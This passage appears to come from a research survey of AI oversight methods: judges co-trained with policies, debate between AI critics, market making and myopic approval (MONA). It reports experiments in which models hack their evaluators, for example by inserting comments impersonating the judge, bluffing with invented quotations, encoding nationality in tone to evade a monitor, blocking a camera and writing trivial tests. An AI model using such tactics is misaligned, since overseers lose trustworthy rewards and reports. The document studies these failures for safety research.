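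Failing to find a proof does not show that an answer is wrong, so in that case *JURY-RL* slightly penalises the majority answer and compares the other answers with one another, favouring those with more support. Chen and colleagues compared this fallback with several alternatives, and the table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general ability.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
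|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof, or nothing if no proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or majority vote if no proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, or the *JURY-RL* fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

The full method did about as well as using an answer key. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor scores in the second-to-last row to rewarding a majority answer that no proof supports. But as they define it, that version rewards the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, which is the same as plain majority voting. The two versions still differ by more than seven points on the largest model. This gap must come from an implementation detail or chance, so differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence. The lower rate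 of wrongful acceptance is stronger evidence for proof-based labels.

*JURY-RL* also uses a fixed rule to turn proofs into rewards. A judge trained for accuracy could learn to ignore missing proofs. If half of the answers in the comparison were right, the proof checker accepted about 16% of the wrong ones, and a missing proof was seven times as common for wrong answers as for right ones. Once the policy was right more than seven times in eight, most answers without a proof would still be right, and the most accurate judge would accept them all. A judge with excellent evidence can therefore still defer to the policy if the developer lets accuracy training determine the weight of that evidence. The fixed rule avoids this in the same way as the evidence reward of Luo and colleagues.

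### One model as policy and judge

Sharing weights adds a problem that better evidence may not solve, because every update to the policy also changes the judge. Dash and colleagues call this *gradient coupling*. Write π(y) for the chance that the model produces output y, and r(y) for the score it gives that output. Its average reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all outputs, and a small update changes that sum by

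Σ r(y)Δπ(y) + Σ π(y)Δr(y)

The first term grows when the model produces more of the outputs it scores highly. The second term grows when the model gives higher scores to the outputs it already produces. The second term is zero if the judge is frozen.

The second route can also offer a larger reward. Suppose the reviewer and the large model are the same model. Half of its changes are right, and it accepts 70% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, so its average reward is 0.50. Learning to do every task perfectly would raise the reward to 0.70, while learning only to accept everything would raise it to 1.

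Dash and colleagues identify a second cause of the drift towards approval. A model will often approve mistakes that it is likely to make itself. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of answers from other sources can miss this, because during training the verifier mostly judges its own answers.

They broke each instruction into a checklist and rewarded the policy, a seven-billion-parameter model, for the share of items the judge marked as met. When the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps on instructions that a program can check, almost the same as at the start. When the policy and judge shared weights without safeguards, the score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. The runs differ in length, but they suggest that a judge too weak to improve the policy can make it worse once training can change the judge's standards.

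In the correction, the model labels its recent answers by voting repeatedly on each checklist item. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes say it is met, and a negative one if at most 37.5% do. The penalty for approval applies to any item that received at least one yes vote in an answer that did not pass the whole checklist. This counters the drift towards approval, but too large a penalty would also discourage the model from approving good work.

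With known labels and a large penalty, the score rose from 73.9% to 74.8% after 100 steps. It reached 75.6% with a smaller penalty, 76.3% with recent answers, and 77.0% with eight votes per item instead of three. A frozen judge with 20 billion parameters brought the same policy to 82.4% after 200 steps. The corrected runs were a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the correction stops the drift or only slows it.

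A model can still benefit from its own scores. *ACE-RL* (2025) reports that a four-billion-parameter model scored 81.8 on a benchmark of writing quality when trained on its own judgements, and 79.7 when trained on overall scores from an eight-billion-parameter judge. But the self-trained model checked its answers against specific constraints, so both the judge and the method of judging differed. Writing also has no answer key to show whether high scores reflect better work.

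Some developers keep part of the reward outside the judge's control. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. The model could raise its score by inserting praise for its own predictions, so a rule-based check supplies a fraction of the reward. If a tenth of the reward comes from a perfect check and the rest from a judge that accepts every output, right outputs still earn 0.1 more than wrong ones. But if the judge scores wrong outputs more than about 0.11 higher than right ones, the combined reward also favours the wrong ones.

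### Deference, agreement and inflated scores

A judge may accept nearly everything for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One is deference, in which the judge becomes more accurate while its reward gap closes. Independent labels alone do not prevent deference, because they confirm that the policy is usually right. The developer has to change the mix of examples or reward the judge for using evidence.

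In mutual agreement, the labels follow the answers the policy gives most often, so the judge can appear accurate while both are wrong. One warning sign is that the policy's answers become less varied. Chen and colleagues found that majority voting quickly reduced the number of different answers per problem, while *JURY-RL* kept it high. Independent labels help because they can contradict the answer the judge and policy agree on.

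Scores are inflated when the judge accepts more outputs but the work hasn't improved. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* measures this inflation as the judge's acceptance rate minus the policy's accuracy, and shows that the difference cannot exceed the share of outputs that are wrong. In its main experiment the difference reached 74 percentage points, because the policy was right only 20% of the time. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that defers to it completely overstates the policy's accuracy by only 10 points. The measure can therefore reveal severe inflation, but it can make complete deference look minor when the policy is usually right.

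A saved copy of the original judge helps show which model has changed. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the saved copy also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training, so the answers had become more convincing. If the company's reviewer had only learned to defer, or if shared weights had made it lenient, a saved copy would still flag 70% of wrong changes. In the second case, however, the reviewer's accuracy on independent labels would have fallen instead of risen.

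None of these experiments trains a weak judge alongside a clearly stronger policy. *V1*, *CoVerRL* and the self-verifying runs of Dash and colleagues use one model for both roles, the proof checker in *JURY-RL* does not learn, and Rahman and colleagues have no separate judge. Kirchner and colleagues come closer because their verifier is far smaller than its prover, but they gave it answer-key labels and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A direct test of the deference argument would leave the examples in their natural proportions and measure whether the reward gap closes as the policy becomes more accurate than the judge's own check.

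## Whether an opponent in debate keeps the judge checking

The deference argument assumes that the judge has one strong adviser. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the judge two. The two agents take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The company could do something similar by having a second copy of the large model argue against every change before the reviewer decides.

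When two equally capable copies disagree, the reviewer cannot decide between them by trusting the stronger model, so it has to examine the point they disagree about. A good objection also makes that point easier to check. For example, if the critic has found an input that crashes the code, the reviewer only has to run that one test.

However, the reviewer could learn to trust the critic's role instead of a particular model. The critic has read the change, speaks last and is far more capable than the reviewer, so rejecting whatever the critic attacks may earn the reviewer more reward than checking.

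### When the critic is more reliable than the check

Suppose the critic labels each change right or wrong and is correct 85% of the time. The reviewer's own check is still correct 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the critic's. The company trains the reviewer on equal numbers of right and wrong changes, which was enough to stop it deferring to the policy.

The critic calls a change faulty and the check passes it for 0.85 × 0.3 = 25.5% of wrong changes and 0.15 × 0.7 = 10.5% of right ones. Such a change is wrong 71% of the time, so the reviewer should reject it. By the same arithmetic, the reviewer should accept a change that the critic approves and the check flags. A reviewer trained for accuracy therefore follows the critic every time, and balanced data does not prevent this.

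At first, following the critic raises the reward gap from 0.40 to 0.70. But the gap now depends entirely on how the critic behaves, and in a zero-sum debate the critic earns reward whenever the reviewer rejects a change. If the reviewer always follows the critic, the critic gets the most reward by objecting to everything. The reviewer then rejects everything, and the gap falls to zero. New labels would teach the reviewer to ignore the objections, but until then the policy would be training on useless verdicts.

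If the company trains the reviewer on the policy's changes in their natural proportions, the best rule depends on how good the policy is:

| Share of changes that are right | Most accurate rule for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 29% to 71% | Follow the critic |
| 71% to 93% | Reject only if the critic and the check both object |
| Above 93% | Accept everything |

The middle row favors debate. When 90% of changes are right and there is no critic, the reviewer's check has no effect on the most accurate verdict. With a critic, the reviewer rejects changes that both of them fault, so it accepts 95.5% of right changes and 40.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.55. It does not defer completely until the policy is right 93% of the time.

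These figures depend on the critic giving its honest opinion and on its mistakes being independent of the reviewer's. If the critic objects to everything, the mere fact that it objects gives the reviewer no information, so the reviewer has to judge each objection on its content. In that case, debate helps only if the reviewer can tell sound objections from unsound ones.

### A trained critic and a frozen judge

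Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in August 2026 whether a critic protects a judge that does not learn. A policy model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems for a smaller judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, it also read a critique by the same policy, and a longer version added the solution writer's rebuttal. A fourth version replaced the judge with the answer key to show roughly how much the policy could learn from perfect rewards.

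In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak. The best accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The comparison uses three baseline runs, four runs with a critic and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the lack of a later decline, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

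The baseline judge also checked less and less. Its visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its assessments became more superficial. Its weights never changed, so the cause must lie in the solutions it was reading rather than in anything it had learned. The policy had learned to insert comments in them that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

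With a critic present, the judge still worked through solutions step by step. The critic pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution.

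When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline, so a second answer alone does not keep the judge checking.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The judge in the main experiment was capable enough to resist most of the critic's tricks. Kenton and colleagues then weakened it by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Against the weaker judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the writer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. The judge's behavior resembles the deference to a role in the worked example, although nobody had trained it to behave this way.

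When the writer could rebut the critique, the weakened judge began to discuss mathematical details again, and the policy became almost as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a single critique. Both debaters still resorted to capital letters and bold type, and the writer accused the critic of misconduct. A rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

Even with the normal judge, early runs without a word limit produced longer critiques, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They attribute the critic's advantage partly to the order of play, since the critic can adapt to a finished solution while the writer has to prepare for any possible attack. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

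Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, found a similar problem on easier mathematics. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as a fixed judge. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to approve the solution in its first turn and condemn it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

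The proposer nevertheless kept improving, and with this judge it ended up more accurate than a proposer trained without a critic. A judge that rejects most right answers can still give a useful training signal if it rejects wrong ones more often. Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 10% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Right answers then earn only 0.08 more reward on average. After GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, the average gap is 0.34, compared with 0.8 under the original 70% reviewer.

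Wells and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from one random seed, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's. Kenton and colleagues add that the policy could already solve most of these problems and had a tight limit on its reasoning. The critic's behaviour is harder to dismiss because it also appeared with a stronger judge, though more slowly. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

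### Why the critic has to learn

Google DeepMind's critic improved alongside the writer, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that this was essential. In early experiments with frozen critics, for which they give no detailed results, debate did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. Presumably the policy can learn which errors a fixed critic misses, just as it can with a fixed judge.

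Other evidence is less clear. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions and keeping the one that did best. Choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone lowered their accuracy, but adding a critic removed this drop. Selecting better critiques in the same way produced small further gains that were not statistically significant. However, the experiment used just ten programming problems, and choosing among a model's existing outputs cannot produce the new tactics that training can.

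Kenton and colleagues also asked whether the critic could have been more useful. They froze the writer and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for persuading the weaker, frozen judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from, or too unlikely to change its first assessment.

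Training the judge to trust the critic more would make it easier to persuade with valid critiques, but also easier to fool with bluffs. The judge needs to get better at telling the two apart.

The study therefore supports training a critic together with the policy. It does not directly test training the judge with them, because the judge was never updated. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating a reward model during training, because the critic's ability grows with the policy's, but they did not compare the two. The frozen judge in their experiment has a way of judging that is fixed in advance, like the strategy of the leading player in a prover-verifier game. A judge trained for accuracy with the same critic might have learned to ignore the critic's quibbles, or to follow the critic.

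Debate also requires both sides to try to win. Kenton and colleagues note that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting from models that do not yet collude.

### Claims to verify and testimony to summarise

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when judges make good use of a critic. The study did not train any models. In five pairings, a stronger model answered programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, the same model acted as critic, and a weaker model then judged the answer. The critic could agree with the answer. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

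In the discussion of a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues published a table of the change in balanced accuracy for each pairing. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so the change in the reward gap is twice as large. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

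| Debater and judge | Task | Change in reward gap | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.29 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.28 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.02 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.01 | 67% | 53% |

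The first three pairings improved substantially, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two changed no more than chance would explain. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims for itself instead of summarising them like a witness's testimony. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at classifying answers and the judges checked far less when a critic was present. With only five pairings, the experiment cannot show which condition matters more.

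The first condition creates a problem for joint training. It is nearly the same as the condition in the worked example, where a reviewer trained for accuracy followed the critic because the critic was more reliable than the reviewer's own check. Training would therefore give the judge the strongest reason to defer to the critic in the pairings where the critic helps most.

The judges in the successful pairings may already have been accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them. Their scores came within three points of the critic's, and in the later post, Elasky and colleagues describe the judges' behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping". In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge classified 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have scored zero when the critic was wrong, so this one kept some independence.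 The questions the critic got wrong were probably also harder, which may explain part of the drop.

The high rates of checking in the table do not rule out deference, because they cover only correct verdicts. They don't show whether the judge checked when a critic led it to a wrong verdict.

Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Further rounds of argument barely changed the verdicts, though Elasky and colleagues point out that those rounds might still matter in training. In mathematics, which they added later, the comparison with consultancy overstated the critic's benefit. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 with a critic and 0.68 in consultancy, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so the critic had only offset the harm done by the consultant's persuasion.

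A commenter on the post objected that this format is a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, since the critic can agree and doesn't have to beat an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. The format therefore shows how judges treat a critic that gives its honest view, while the runs by Wells and colleagues show what a critic learns when it is rewarded for every rejection.

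### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned, opposing sides. They debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Since the same model argued both sides, the judge had no stronger debater to trust. The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

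In the main experiment, people chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When they instead heard a single consultant argue for one statement, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be chance.

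The title claims a stronger contrast than these numbers support. The people started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had far more to gain, and after the debate they were still much less accurate than either model had been before it. But the results do show that a judge can get worse even when it has no stronger side to defer to. Adding an opponent removes one reason for the judge not to check, but it doesn't give the judge a better way to check.

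Adding more judges did not reliably help the models either. When several copies of one model deliberated, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected theirs. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Among people, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### Training the judge on debates

Most research on debate trains the debaters but not the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had found none. The debaters argued over two possible answers to a reading question, and each had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Wells and colleagues assume that a developer will fine-tune the judge to match human verdicts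 on a small set of debates, then keep it fixed.

As in debates with assigned sides, a company could train its reviewer on examples in which the critic is right only half the time, whether the change is right or wrong. This could avoid teaching the reviewer to follow the critic, because doing so would be no better than guessing. The reviewer would have to use its own check or examine the arguments. But it would also stop learning from the critic's opinion, and if it gained nothing from the arguments themselves, its reward gap would be 0.40 instead of 0.70.

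Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, trained a judge on similar debates about whether an online video is promoting a scam. One debater always argues that it is and the other that it is not, and a program confirms that their quotations appear in the source. The judge sees the video as well as the debate, and it trains on labels that people have verified.

Wang and colleagues were concerned that a debater might argue differently about videos it had trained on, so a judge trained on those arguments would be unprepared for the ones it met in use. They therefore used *cross-fitting*, in which they split the training videos into two halves, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the half it had not seen. The judge learned from these debates, from others written by a stronger model, and from some videos with no debate. The videos without debates matter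 for deference because the judge has no advice to follow and can learn only from its own check.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a misleading argument overturned a verdict that the judge had gotten right without it. This happened 12.9% of the time when the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model, had trained only on videos and labels, and 2.2% of the time after it trained on debates. The judge trained on debates was also slightly more accurate when it saw no debate, at 93.3% compared with 92.7%. Training on debates can therefore make a judge harder to mislead without making it worse at checking on its own. But Wang and colleagues did not test the method without cross-fitting, so it is unclear how much that step contributed.

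Their judge also had little reason to defer to a debater. About a third of the videos were scams, so trusting the debater who always denied that a video was a scam would have given the right verdict only two-thirds of the time, while the judge's own check was right more than 92% of the time. The debaters were the same size as the judge and did not keep training to beat it. The company's reviewer, however, has a much weaker check and faces a critic that would adapt to every update.

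The company could still use parts of the method. It could train one critic on each half of its tasks, have each critic argue against changes from the other half, and include some changes with no critique. The changes without critiques would preserve the reviewer's ability to check, but they would not ensure that it checked when it had a critique.

### Debaters that do not know the judge

A judge that keeps learning also changes the problem for the debaters. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most theory assumes the debaters know how the judge will respond. In their model, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a set of possible judges. For each question, one debater proposes an answer, which counts as a mistake if it is wrong. The two debaters then exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but never the true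 answer.

Lechner and colleagues' first result concerns the critic's reward. If the proposer has a correct answer and an argument that nobody can refute, the critic loses whatever it does. This could happen in every round, so a critic judged only by its worst-case losses does equally well with any strategy, including agreeing with the proposer. They construct an example in which such a critic leaves the proposer permanently wrong with a probability of one quarter. When the critic's losses count only in rounds it could have won, the expected number of mistakes in the same example drops to at most 1.5, however long the debates continue.

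Competition can fail even with this better objective. In another example, opposed debaters are wrong on half of the questions in the worst case, while cooperating debaters, who choose their arguments together to find out what kind of judge they face, make at most one mistake. The theory assumes that cooperating debaters want to find the truth, so this result does not show that cooperation would be safer in practice.

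The third result is about unreliable judges. Suppose cooperating debaters can limit their mistakes to d when the judge is reliable. Lechner and colleagues show that if k of the verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d times k for some sets of judges. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answers apart from k corrupted ones, and eventually makes mistakes at about the rate of the corruption. The debaters do worse because they see only verdicts, so they have no direct way to notice that they were wrong.

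The theory assumes a fixed judge, but it suggests a drawback to updating one. If the company retrains its reviewer, some earlier verdicts will no longer match what the new reviewer would decide. For debaters trained on those verdicts, the mismatches act as judging errors, even if the new reviewer is better. Keeping the reviewer frozen for long periods would reduce this problem.

### Predicting what the judge will finally believe

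Hubinger (2020), in *AI Safety via Market Making*, proposed training a model to predict how likely a human judge will be to answer yes to a yes-or-no question after reading an adversary's arguments. The adversary reads the prediction and writes an argument meant to shift the judge's view as far from it as possible. The model then makes a new prediction, and the two repeat these steps until the predictions settle. Finally, the judge reads the arguments and gives an estimate. The model learns to make every prediction match that estimate, and the adversary gets a higher reward the further its argument moves the next prediction. After training, the developer keeps the model and discards the adversary.

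Suppose the model predicts a 90% chance that an engineer will judge a code change correct. The adversary presents an input that crashes the code, and the engineer's estimate ends up at 20%. The next time the model sees a similar change, it should predict 20% immediately, and the adversary will get no reward for repeating the argument. Hubinger compares the prediction to a market price that already reflects every argument a trader could make.

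This arrangement doesn't reward the model for simply following the adversary, because the model has to predict which arguments will still convince the human at the end. But the human may defer to the adversary instead. The model's labels are the human's beliefs after reading the adversary's arguments, so they are not independent of the adversary. If a false argument convinces the human more than any true one, an accurate model will predict the false belief. Hubinger acknowledges that this can happen, as it can in debate. He suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it can earn reward by exposing its own past lies.

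A reply to the post argued that market making also demands more of the human than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the human in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments. Its example is adding up a long list of numbers when each argument can cover only two. In a debate, the critic can dispute the sum of one half of the list, then one half of that half, until only two numbers remain. For 1,024 numbers this takes about ten steps, whereas market making needs about a thousand arguments. The human could read fewer by accepting the model's predictions for the smaller sums, but would then be trusting unchecked answers.

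## Whether an approving overseer may learn from the agent or from outcomes

The company's large model usually fixes a payment system in several steps, such as deciding what to test, writing the change and running the tests, and each step affects the ones after it. Under approval-based oversight, the reviewer rates each step without waiting for its results. The ratings can be no better than the reviewer's foresight, so the company will want to improve them. It can easily get training data from the results of past tasks and from the model's own explanations of its steps, but training the reviewer on either can bring back the problem that approval was meant to prevent.

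### Rating actions instead of results

Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. An agent trained on results may have a reason to disable an alarm that would report its failures, but Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of disabling it.

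Both the safety and the limits of the scheme therefore depend on Hugh's understanding. No other way of choosing actions would earn higher ratings, but Arbital notes that Arthur can still miss actions whose good consequences Hugh cannot foresee. In chess, for example, Arthur would pass over a winning sacrifice if Hugh thought it was a blunder.

Hugh's rating also depends on what he can find out about the action. Suppose he wants an original painting. The agent has seen far more paintings than he has, so he may not be able to tell an original from a copy. If the agent looks pictures up in an external memory, Hugh can inspect the record of what it opened, but he would need a way of reading the agent's weights if training has stored the pictures there. The overseer needs all the information the agent has about how good its action is, or training may reward an action with a flaw that only the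 agent could detect. Christiano calls this the *informed oversight* problem.

Christiano's wider plan was to keep the overseer stronger than the agent. A person would rate the agent's actions with help from copies of an earlier agent, and the overseer and agent would grow stronger together. The person and the copies could spend much more time on an action than the agent had, but training might still have left patterns in the agent's weights that they could not reconstruct by reasoning. The company starts from a worse position because its reviewer is weaker than the model it rates.

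### Actions the overseer cannot explain

An overseer could protect itself by giving a low rating to every action it does not understand. But some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that can never take them will lose to one that can. Strengthening the overseer may not help, because by the time it understands one such action, the agent may have found more complicated ones. It is also unclear what it means to understand an action, since the overseer will foresee some of its consequences and not others.

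The agent could explain its action, but the overseer also needs to hear what is wrong with the action, and that requires an opponent, as in debate. The agent may also be unable to put into words a pattern it learned from millions of training examples.

The overseer could instead rely on experience and approve actions like those that worked before, but it may not be able to tell which actions worked. Suppose the agent's job is to protect a network, and the overseer learns of attacks only through a detector. The overseer would see no reports of attacks whether the agent stopped them or disabled the detector.

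People can make this mistake without any AI. An engineer who tries different settings until an alarm stops may have broken the alarm. Someone who works out a solution by careful reasoning usually knows why it works, while someone who rates another's solution may not. But people also rely on habits that have worked for reasons they never learned, and an overseer barred from using them would be badly handicapped. Through such habits, past outcomes can shape an overseer's approval even if nobody shows it the result of the action it is rating.

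### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward for undesired behaviour through at least two steps, each of them necessary.

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximises

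r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[v(sᵢ₊₁)]

where r is the immediate reward and v is the expected sum of later rewards. The second term gives the agent a reason to prepare now for reward it will collect later. MONA removes that term and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose every step looks useful to the overseer. In practice, a developer can split each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then apply the usual update.

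Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each event to whatever it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. For an ordinary agent, such paths run through every later state and reward, while for a MONA agent they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. By this theorem, MONA removes the incentive to set up future hacks but leaves an incentive to manipulate the approval itself.

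Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the program earned reward for the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same easy test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across the problems, MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on tests they had not written.

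David Lindner, one of the researchers on the project, qualified this result in an interview with Filan (2025). Ten copies of one correct test are all correct, so a scorer that judged only correctness would rate them as highly as ten different correct tests. Lindner said that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to broader tests, although its instructions did not mention them, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. If the company co-trained such a scorer to match records of which tests were correct, it could remove the preference for broader tests that made the method work.

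The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A frozen model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

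The ordinary agent exceeded that limit while almost never triggering the monitor, because it hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned of very little disposable income. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

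The third environment was a four-by-four grid on which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. Agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to block it, while MONA agents, which optimised one step at a time, did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, so a poor overseer can lead a developer to return to the longer horizons at which hacks appear.

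### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how the loan agent earned approval for its summary. They gave the summary to a frozen model that accepted or rejected the loan, and used the score of that decision as the approval, instead of asking a model to rate the summary. The trained agent still optimised only one step, and it could not coordinate with its future self because a different model made the decision.

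The hack returned anyway, because the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model accepted applicants described warmly and rejected those described coldly, so its decisions came to depend on nationality even though nobody had trained it to do this. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the action's real consequences.

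They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer forms its approval | Hacks that approval can reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Very few, but it also rejects plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching it continue | Those that look useful to the overseer in advance |
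| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but does not report as hacks |
| Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | Those the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and scores it as ordinary training would | All those that ordinary training rewards |

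The main experiments used the second method, and the frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth. A reviewer that the company retrains on results every week would combine the second and last methods. It would rate each step without seeing what followed, but its weights would reflect what had followed similar steps.

### A reviewer trained on results

Suppose the company's model chooses a test plan, then writes a program and earns reward if the program passes the tests. The model can write thorough tests, or thin ones that a poor program will pass. A third option is to generate thousands of random payments and check that the totals balance. The reviewer is unfamiliar with this plan, but it leads to better programs.

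| Test plan | Reviewer's approval | Program passes its own tests | Program really works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.80 | 60% | 60% |
| Thin | 0.50 | 95% | 30% |
| Random payments | 0.40 | 85% | 85% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a plan for its approval plus the later test result. Thin tests earn 1.45, thorough tests 1.40 and random payments 1.25, so the model learns to write thin tests even though the reviewer rates them poorly. MONA rewards only the approval, so the model learns to write thorough tests.

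Now suppose the company trains the reviewer on the pass rates, and each week its approval of a plan moves a fifth of the way towards the pass rate that followed such plans. After two weeks, it still rates thorough tests higher, at 0.73 against 0.66 for thin ones. After three weeks, it rates thin tests 0.72 and thorough ones 0.70. The model still looks only one step ahead, but it now gets a higher reward for writing thin tests. If the training continues, the reviewer goes from rating thorough tests 0.30 higher than thin ones to rating them 0.35 lower.

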